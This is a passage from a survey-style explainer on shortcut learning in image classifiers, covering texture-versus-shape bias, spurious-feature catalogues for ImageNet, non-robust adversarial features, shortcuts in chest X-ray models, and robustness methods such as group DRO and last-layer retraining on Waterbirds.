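People recognise objects mainly by shape, and in the 2010s many researchers assumed that convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, did too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested this by removing texture from images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But the networks had never trained on such pictures, which could explain their poor performance.

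Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which the two cues disagree. A style-transfer program, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, gave a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified the result as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. The full test had 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, all made from images that four networks had recognised correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

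$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

One likely reason is that a network can predict ImageNet's labels without using shape. A modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines but meant that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. The patch-based network's top-five accuracy was only 10% on this version. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. The architecture and the labels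 had not changed, so the original reliance on texture was not a limit of the network.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They have three complaints about the conflict pictures:

- The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline, such as parts of a chair.
- It covers the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it.
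- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object to asking which cue a network follows in a conflict, because it might follow the more conspicuous one without needing it to recognise ordinary photographs. To measure how much networks need each cue, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts its overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges weakens texture, and greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

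| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic network relies mainly on local shape, and suggest that the earlier experiment may have made this look like a texture bias. The modern version of ResNet-50 has the same architecture, so better training accounts for much of the improvement. CLIP, which learns from captions as well as pictures, came closest to people. The ranking of cues also depends on the kind of image. Smoothing the texture hurt networks trained on satellite images the most, and several medical networks depended heavily on colour.

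This method has a weakness too, because shuffling tiles may simply do more damage than smoothing surfaces. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on one scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories before and after an alteration:

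$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad J = \frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}}$$

An index of zero means that the categories remain as distinct as before. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with smooth warping, which disrupts shape. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

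It does not settle the dispute, though. Jiang and colleagues changed how the images were altered as well as the scale. Warping leaves no artificial edges between tiles, and at one typical setting ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy on warped images, compared with 28% on images with shuffled tiles. Blurring removes some fine outlines along with the texture, and in Burgert and colleagues' measurements it preserved less shape than their own smoothing filter. Some of the loss from blurring could therefore be a loss of local shape. The index also depends on the chosen measurements, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

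Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They note that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The original conflict pictures were also hard to recognise. When networks could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. Kim and colleagues instead made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, using ten categories that people know by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they know by texture, such as brain coral. Their score for each cue is the average of 1/r over the pictures, where r is the right answer's position in the network's ranking of all the categories. By this measure, texture accounts for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared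 with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

| Method | What it measures | Result for a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues (Geirhos and colleagues) | Which cue decides the answer when they disagree | Texture, in 78% of decisions |
| Removing a cue (Burgert and colleagues) | How much accuracy depends on a cue in ordinary photographs | Local shape matters most |
| Removing a cue at matched damage (Jiang and colleagues) | The same, after correcting for how much information each alteration destroys | Texture matters more than shape |
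| One cue at a time (Kim and colleagues) | How well the network can recognise a category from one cue alone | About equal |

These results can all be true of one network, just as a person may recognise a friend equally well by face or by voice and still trust the face when the two disagree. When both cues predict the label in the training set, the conflict test comes closest to showing which rule the network learned, because its pictures are disambiguating examples. However, its pictures are also the least natural of those used in the tests. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture now looks doubtful, but the finding that changing the training pictures changes which cue a network uses has held up better.

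### Catalogues of spurious features

Texture and shape belong to the object, but many other clues, such as the water around an otter, do not. Nobody can list these clues in advance for 1,000 categories. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced a way to find them with a modest amount of human labour. It defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it.

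Singla and Feizi started with a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with small alterations designed to mislead it. Its second-to-last layer contains 2,048 artificial neurons, many of which become active for things a person can recognise, such as a beak or a patch of grass. For each category, they multiplied each neuron's average activity by the weight connecting it to that category and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Five crowd workers then looked at the five pictures that activated each neuron most, heatmaps showing which areas activated it, and versions of the pictures altered to exaggerate the feature. Each worker judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, another object or the background, and the majority answer was used.

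Across 232 categories, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 category-feature pairs spurious. They judged all five features spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Wang and colleagues extended the survey to all 1,000 categories and found 630 spurious pairs among 5,000, spread over 357 categories. Both counts cover at most five features per category, so they are a poor guide to the total number of spurious features in ImageNet.

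To test how much other networks depend on a feature found in one network, Singla and Feizi added faint visual noise to the region of each picture that contained the feature. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) in clean pictures. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all categories, the four networks they tested lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

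Wang and colleagues avoided altering the pictures. They gave every photograph x in category c a score for how strongly it shows that category's spurious features:

$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here S(c) is the set of neurons the workers marked as spurious for category c, r is a neuron's activity, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activity within the category. Photographs of otters in water score high, and those of otters on land score low. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation photographs of each category. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the low-scoring photographs, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average.

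The models also tended to fail on the same categories. Across categories, the gaps of any two models had an average correlation of 0.69, and the gaps varied about three times as much between categories as between models. Wang and colleagues infer that the training data matter far more than the training method. That is plausible, but nearly all 89 models had trained on ImageNet, so the study could not vary the data directly.

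For about 16% of the categories, models were less accurate when the spurious feature was prominent. Accuracy on car wheels was 54 points lower when the body of the car, the spurious feature, was prominent. The models presumably labelled the picture as a kind of car, which was often a fair description. Almost 64% of the spurious features in the catalogue were core features of some other category, so no single list of forbidden features could apply to the whole dataset. Flowers, for example, are spurious for "monarch butterfly" and core for "daisy".

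Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard by calling a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the label when the object is absent. They found 322 candidates in 233 categories and checked a selection against real photographs. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures clearly show a bird feeder, and four different classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without a bird as "hummingbird". Some of those pictures showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is an ImageNet category. Classifiers also labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". The ordinary test set would not reveal these mistakes because it has no category for an empty feeder.

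Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the features and, for each, collected 75 photographs that show the feature without the object. They measured how well a classifier separates these from real examples of the category using the AUC, the probability that a random real example gets a higher score than a random photograph without the object. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. Some of these features, such as bird feeders and flags, are categories in the larger version. Giving a feature its own label is one way to make the task more explicit. The scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice, because the collection includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers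 misclassified.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Crowd workers can only mark features that they can recognise. Networks also use patterns that look like noise to people, or that people don't notice at all. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change patterns that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

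They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst alteration δ from a permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

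A useful feature that fails the second condition is called *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that meets the first condition, whether or not it meets the second.

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features pointed to the right class:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
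2. For each training picture, they chose a new target category, so that a picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They altered the picture very slightly until the network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed the same dog.
4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, then tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

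The new networks did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, even though a person looking through their training set would think nearly all of it was mislabelled. A network that learned only what people see in the images would have learned nothing useful from that set.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
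| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed target for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the alterations could leak a little visible information about the target, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. The experiment in the last row guards against that explanation. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network still scored 43.7%, so it must have picked up the invisible patterns even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels.

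The patterns also work on photographs that played no part in training, so they are not statistical flukes. Ilyas and colleagues call the problem a "human" one, because a tail or an ear has no special status for a classifier trained only for accuracy. On this view, the network solved the task in the labels, but people had a narrower task in mind. They wanted a classifier whose answer would stay the same after a change that nobody can see, and the labels did not specify this.

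Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature of cats should be useful to more than one kind of learner. They made training images containing only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train models without labels, adding a simple classifier afterwards. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels on the non-robust images reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on ordinary images. A method that learns by comparing altered copies of images kept 7.4%, and one that learns by removing noise kept 14.1%. With robust images, all three kept between 77% and 88%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts of one style of training. Both sets of images came from networks trained with labels, so their origin alone does not explain the difference between robust and non-robust images.

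Some adversarial examples do not work by changing predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs". The paper also confirms that a network can learn to classify real images from data that look mislabelled. The objection by Li and colleagues limits how general the predictive patterns are, but it does not overturn the main result. For a classifier trained on labels, these patterns are predictive but unintended, like grass in pictures of cows.

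Whether to discourage a classifier from using invisible patterns depends on how people will use it. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five kinds of medical image. Invisible patterns alone gave 81.6% accuracy at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%, and 59.2% on tissue slides with nine categories. Training that suppresses such patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides with blur, noise and similar damage. X-rays were the exception, as this training did not give the best results on damaged ones. The study used small networks and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so its numbers may not apply to hospital systems.

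### Chest drains and hospital scanners

Medical datasets also contain visible shortcuts, which can matter more than those in ImageNet. A well-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. The labels are correct, but a classifier is most useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

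In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues studied a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays. The labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports for diagnoses. The classifier had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist then marked which of the positive test cases had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated cases may be harder for other reasons as well, but the overall score hid a serious weakness in the cases that matter most.

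An X-ray can show signs of which hospital or scanner it came from, and a network can use those signs to predict the diagnosis. John Zech and colleagues studied X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). In the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% in those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place on the X-ray to show left and right. Within Mount Sinai, images from portable scanners, used for patients too ill to move, also looked different from the rest.

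A network trained on both collections to detect pneumonia reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Zech and colleagues also calculated that a classifier that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital would reach an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. This is a structural conflict in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because a network that uses the hospital as a clue gets a better test score than one that doesn't.

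The concern remains with larger models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested models that learn from X-rays and radiologists' reports, without a separate label for each disease. Across five datasets from different countries, the models missed disease in women and Black patients more often than radiologists did, and the gap was larger still for Black women. The models' internal representations also contained considerable information about patients' demographics. The models could have used this information as a shortcut, though its presence doesn't prove that they based their diagnoses on it. Training on reports instead of labels still leaves the model to learn which parts of the image should count.

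### Equal scores, unequal failures

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, much like the 100 copies of BERT. The copies' accuracy on the ordinary test averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests* on the copies, which check for a property that the ordinary test does not cover. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. A larger network that had first trained on far more photographs did much better on these images, but accuracy still varied more among its copies than it did on the ordinary test.

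D'Amour and colleagues followed the same plan in their medical experiments. They trained several copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed about equally on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. Networks that identify skin conditions had similar overall scores but differed in their performance on particular skin types. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records had nearly the same test scores, but their predictions changed in different ways when the team altered the recorded time of day and the pattern of laboratory tests, both of which reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill a patient is.

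A hospital can use a stress test to find out which of these models to avoid, but only if someone has thought to test the effect of the camera. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend that developers list the properties they need for a particular use and test for each one, because the labelled images do not specify those properties.

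## Waterbirds: marking the irrelevant feature in the data

A developer who suspects a spurious feature can test for it, and can also record the feature next to each training label and change the training so that the model gains little by using it. Researchers often evaluate such methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

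They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and sorted them into waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds. They then pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto an ocean or lake and the other 5% onto a forest, and did the reverse with the landbirds. The task is to name the type of bird. Type and background together define four groups in the training set of 4,795 pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
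|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73%) | 184 (4%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1%) | 1,057 (22%) |

A rule that uses only the background is 95% accurate on these pictures, but the 240 it gets wrong include every picture in the two small groups. In the test set, half of each type of bird appears on each background, so there are enough of the unusual pictures to measure accuracy on them. Researchers report two scores. *Average accuracy* weights the groups by their shares of the training set, as an ordinary held-out test would. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

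### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, minimises the average loss over all n training examples. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) computes the average loss within each group g, which has n_g examples, and minimises the largest of these averages:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ordinary}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \qquad\quad \hat\theta_{\text{group DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

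Here θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for the loss on one example. Two invented classifiers show how the choice changes, with the error rate standing in for the loss:

| Error rate | Classifier that leans on the background | Classifier that leans on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1% | 6% |
| Landbirds on water | 20% | 7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 40% | 9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3% | 8% |
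| Average over all pictures | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Worst group | 40% | 9% |

Ordinary training favors the first classifier because its average error is lower, while group DRO favors the second even though it makes far more mistakes in total. The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each example's update to the network by its group's weight. The model never receives the group labels as input and doesn't need them after training.

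At first this worked poorly. A large network can memorise all 240 exceptions, and once its training loss is near zero in every group, it satisfies both formulas. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. It made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to predict hair colour and the spurious feature is gender.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights 10,000 times more heavily than usual. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, while ordinary training no longer fitted the rare pictures and fell to 21.3%. They also added a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, because small groups are easier to memorise. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for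 the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

Their final comparison used the best settings they found for each method:

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Drawing equally often from every group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Sampling the groups equally does nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues formed six groups from the three labels and the presence or absence of a negation. Equal sampling there had slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. They suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rarest group. On Waterbirds, the choice of examples within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained models on subsets with the same number of pictures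 from each group, and got 64.0% worst-group accuracy from easy examples and 52.2% from difficult ones.

### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO retrains the whole network, as if a network that relies on the background had never learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether such networks do learn to recognise the bird in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on the usual pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

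| Training pictures whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, usual pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so its labels matched the background as well as the bird. It could still tell the birds apart almost perfectly with the background removed, but when both were present, it often classified the image by the background.

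These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has several categories of bird, so they may have learned little about birds from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, with a simple digit on top and a harder image below that was meant to decide the label. When the two always matched in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. But a simple classifier could usually recover the lower image's category from the network's internal features. For the pairing most unequal in difficulty, digits with photographs of cars and trucks, this worked well only if some training examples broke the correlation.

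This suggests a repair that changes only the network's last layer, which multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results to score each label. *Deep feature reweighting* replaces that layer with a new one, fitted on a small set in which all four groups are equally large. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues took this set from the 1,199 validation pictures, so the 4,795 training pictures needed no group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

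The balanced pictures are too few to teach a network what a waterbird looks like. They mainly show which of the network's existing features the label refers to. McCoy and colleagues made a similar guess about BERT and grammar, but the evidence here is more direct because everything below the last layer stays fixed.

However, the method can only reweight what the network has already learned. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

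It also needs pictures from the rare groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) avoids this need by first training a model's image representation to be insensitive to backgrounds. The model's worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird matched its background. This required no labels for the rare groups, but someone still had to decide that the model should ignore backgrounds.

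### Comparing environments

*Invariant risk minimisation* turns Arjovsky and colleagues' idea of comparing environments into a training method that needs no group labels. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The best weight for grass would differ from country to country, so the method should leave grass out of the representation.

This is difficult to solve exactly, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that the simplified version used in practice can miss the stable rule even in very simple problems. But an exact solution would discard every feature whose meaning changes between environments, however useful the feature is in one of them.

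*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much accuracy a linear classifier with two features loses by being invariant across two contexts. One feature is equally informative in both contexts. The other is more informative in the first but misleading in the second, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it in both. If the stable feature alone gives 84% accuracy and the other is half as noisy in the first context, the paper's formula gives almost 99% accuracy there for a classifier that uses both.

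### Several classifiers and a person to choose

If the labels fit two rules, a developer could also train a classifier for each and ask a person which is right. Simply training several networks doesn't achieve this, because they tend to settle on the same easy feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead gave one network several final layers, or *heads*. All the heads must fit the labelled pictures. On a second, unlabelled set of pictures, training pushes their answers towards statistical independence by lowering the mutual information of each pair of heads:

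$$I(\hat y_1; \hat y_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of unlabelled pictures for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. The mutual information is the average of the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues calculated for words and labels. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could disagree by always predicting the opposite label, which relies on the same feature. Two heads that always predict opposite labels have mutual information as high as two identical heads. A head that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background agree on half of a balanced set, and their mutual information is zero.

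A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head that gets the most right becomes the model. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds without the two small groups, which made the training set completely ambiguous. With two heads and 16 labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. A person can sometimes choose a head without new labels. In a task with stacked images, heatmaps of a single training picture showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph below it.

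The method requires someone to have collected pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds, though the pictures need no labels. Lee and colleagues used the validation set, where half the birds are on the unusual background, and *Agree to Disagree* (2022) used the same pictures for a similar method.

Many other methods that avoid group labels in training still use them to choose settings. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and 62.5% when they used average accuracy. The difference was smaller for Lee and colleagues' method, which scored 85.6% and 81.0%. On CelebA, their method scored 55.0% either way, while Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when researchers used group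 labels to choose its settings.

### Explanations, clicks and marked features

Group labels record one property of each picture, but annotators could also explain their decisions. In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, Newman, Wang and colleagues studied what people write in such explanations. They asked 75 crowd workers whether each of 20 photographs showed a given concept (crossroads, eating, nightstand or old) and had them spend at least a minute on each explanation, as if teaching a computer.

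Of the 1,500 explanations, 26% mentioned objects or attributes that were not in the photograph. A natural way to explain a "no" is to name what is missing. For example, one participant wrote that a picture did not show eating because eating involves putting food into one's mouth and swallowing it. Such an explanation contains a lot of information about the task, but a program cannot turn it into a region of the picture to focus on. A third of the concepts participants mentioned were abstract, such as "style", and only 15% of explanations spelled out their logic with words like "and" or "or".

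In a follow-up, Newman and colleagues had a program define 2,243 concepts by the things that often appear with them. It defined "wetsuit" by water, a surfboard and the colour black. Only 4.9% of the definitions reached an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect. The definitions also rely on the kind of context that counts as spurious in Waterbirds.

Annotators' clicks also give some information about where they look. ImageNet's original annotators clicked on pictures in a grid to select them, and the project kept only their choices. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues repeated the procedure for the whole training set and recorded the clicks and mouse movements. Of the clicks they could check against annotators' bounding boxes, 82.9% landed on the object. Not all of that accuracy reflects attention, because photographers tend to centre objects and clicking near the middle of every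 picture would also hit many of them. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict the click's position along with the label, and report better accuracy and less reliance on backgrounds. A project can save clicks during annotation at no extra cost, but collecting them afterwards, with one annotator per picture, cost $24,000.

Annotators can also mark more directly which features matter in a particular example. Ghosal and colleagues argue that they need to be able to do this because the right features can vary between examples. They blurred and cropped 5% of the birds in Waterbirds. The background is the best remaining clue when the bird is unrecognisable, but it should not matter when the bird is clear. They first train a *feature predictor* on marked examples to tell which case applies, then train the classifier on copies of the pictures with noise over whatever the predictor classifies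 as irrelevant.

| Method | Marks about blurring | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 67% |
| Group DRO with the usual four groups | None | 60% |
| Group DRO with groups that also record blurring | Every picture | 73% |
| Feature predictor | 10% of pictures | 72.8% |

The scores exclude images of blurred birds on misleading backgrounds, which nobody could classify. Group DRO with the usual groups did worse than ordinary training, presumably because it discouraged using the background even when nothing else was visible.

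The feature predictor was 90% accurate with marks on 0.5% of the pictures, or about 24. But only one picture in 20 has a blurred bird, so always answering "clear" would be right about 95% of the time on pictures with the same mix. The predictor's 99.7% accuracy with 5% of pictures marked is more convincing. It learned only whether the bird was blurred, and existing outlines of every bird supplied the rest of the marking.

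Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on real driving data, where people had marked which nearby road users mattered to a self-driving car. The error in predicting the car's path fell from 0.817 to 0.774. Drivers could judge the vehicles in each scene, even though no one could have listed all the relevant traffic situations in advance. In medical imaging, *SpurCon* (2026) reduces the labelling work by having experts mark only a few images for each value of a spurious feature. The program then labels the rest by comparing them with the average of the marked images.

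### Knowing which feature to mark

Someone had to suspect that a model might rely on the background before they could record it, balance it or cover it with noise. Telling a model in words to ignore the background, as a prompt in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does, requires the same suspicion. With a new dataset, there may be no one who knows which feature to suspect.

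Group DRO can work with a rough guess at the irrelevant feature. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment but recorded whether each person wore lipstick instead of their gender, along with four attributes chosen as distractions, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when gender was recorded and 37.8% for ordinary training.

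Programs can also propose candidates for the irrelevant feature. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) compares the weights a classifier has learned for each label with a list of concepts found in the dataset, and ranks the concepts by how close they lie to one label and how far from the others. Before ranking, it removes every concept related to any of the classes, which requires knowledge of the task. The search by Ravuru and Srivastava cannot separate artifacts from core features without such knowledge, because it counts an attribute as an artifact whenever it changes the probability of a label, and core features do that too. The data alone cannot separate them either. As Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack*, two causal accounts can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable.

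Finding one spurious feature can also make matters worse for some pictures. In earlier experiments with UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two spurious features, training a model to ignore one feature made it depend more on the other. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which each feature casts a vote whose strength is its log-odds of being right. If the core feature votes correctly with strength s_c, the classifier is right when

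$$s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums run over the spurious features that training has not neutralised. Suppose the bird's vote has strength 2, the background's 3 and that of some object often in the picture, say a boat, 1.5. These correspond to features that are right about 88%, 95% and 82% of the time.

| Picture | Nothing neutralised | Object neutralised | Background neutralised |
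|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object both help | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Background misleads, object helps | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Background helps, object misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Neutralising the object turns the second row from right to wrong, because the bird outweighed the background only when combined with the object. The worst case still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that it always improves in this model. Neutralising only the background makes every row positive, so a developer needs to find only enough of the strong spurious features for the core feature to outweigh the rest. The proof assumes that the suspected feature has been randomised in every training example. When Alavi edited only half of the examples in simulations, only 35% of the predicted losses appeared.

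Neutralising a feature usually means editing pictures, for instance by swapping the background, and an edit can also damage the bird. In a simulation with otherwise clean data, one such mistake among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it. Alavi's procedure uses a model's mistakes to identify possible spurious features, edits pictures to test each one, and then retrains the model. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library that already contained the right edits. When it generated the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with the exact edits.

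## Examples that fit two rules: MSGS and AmbiBench

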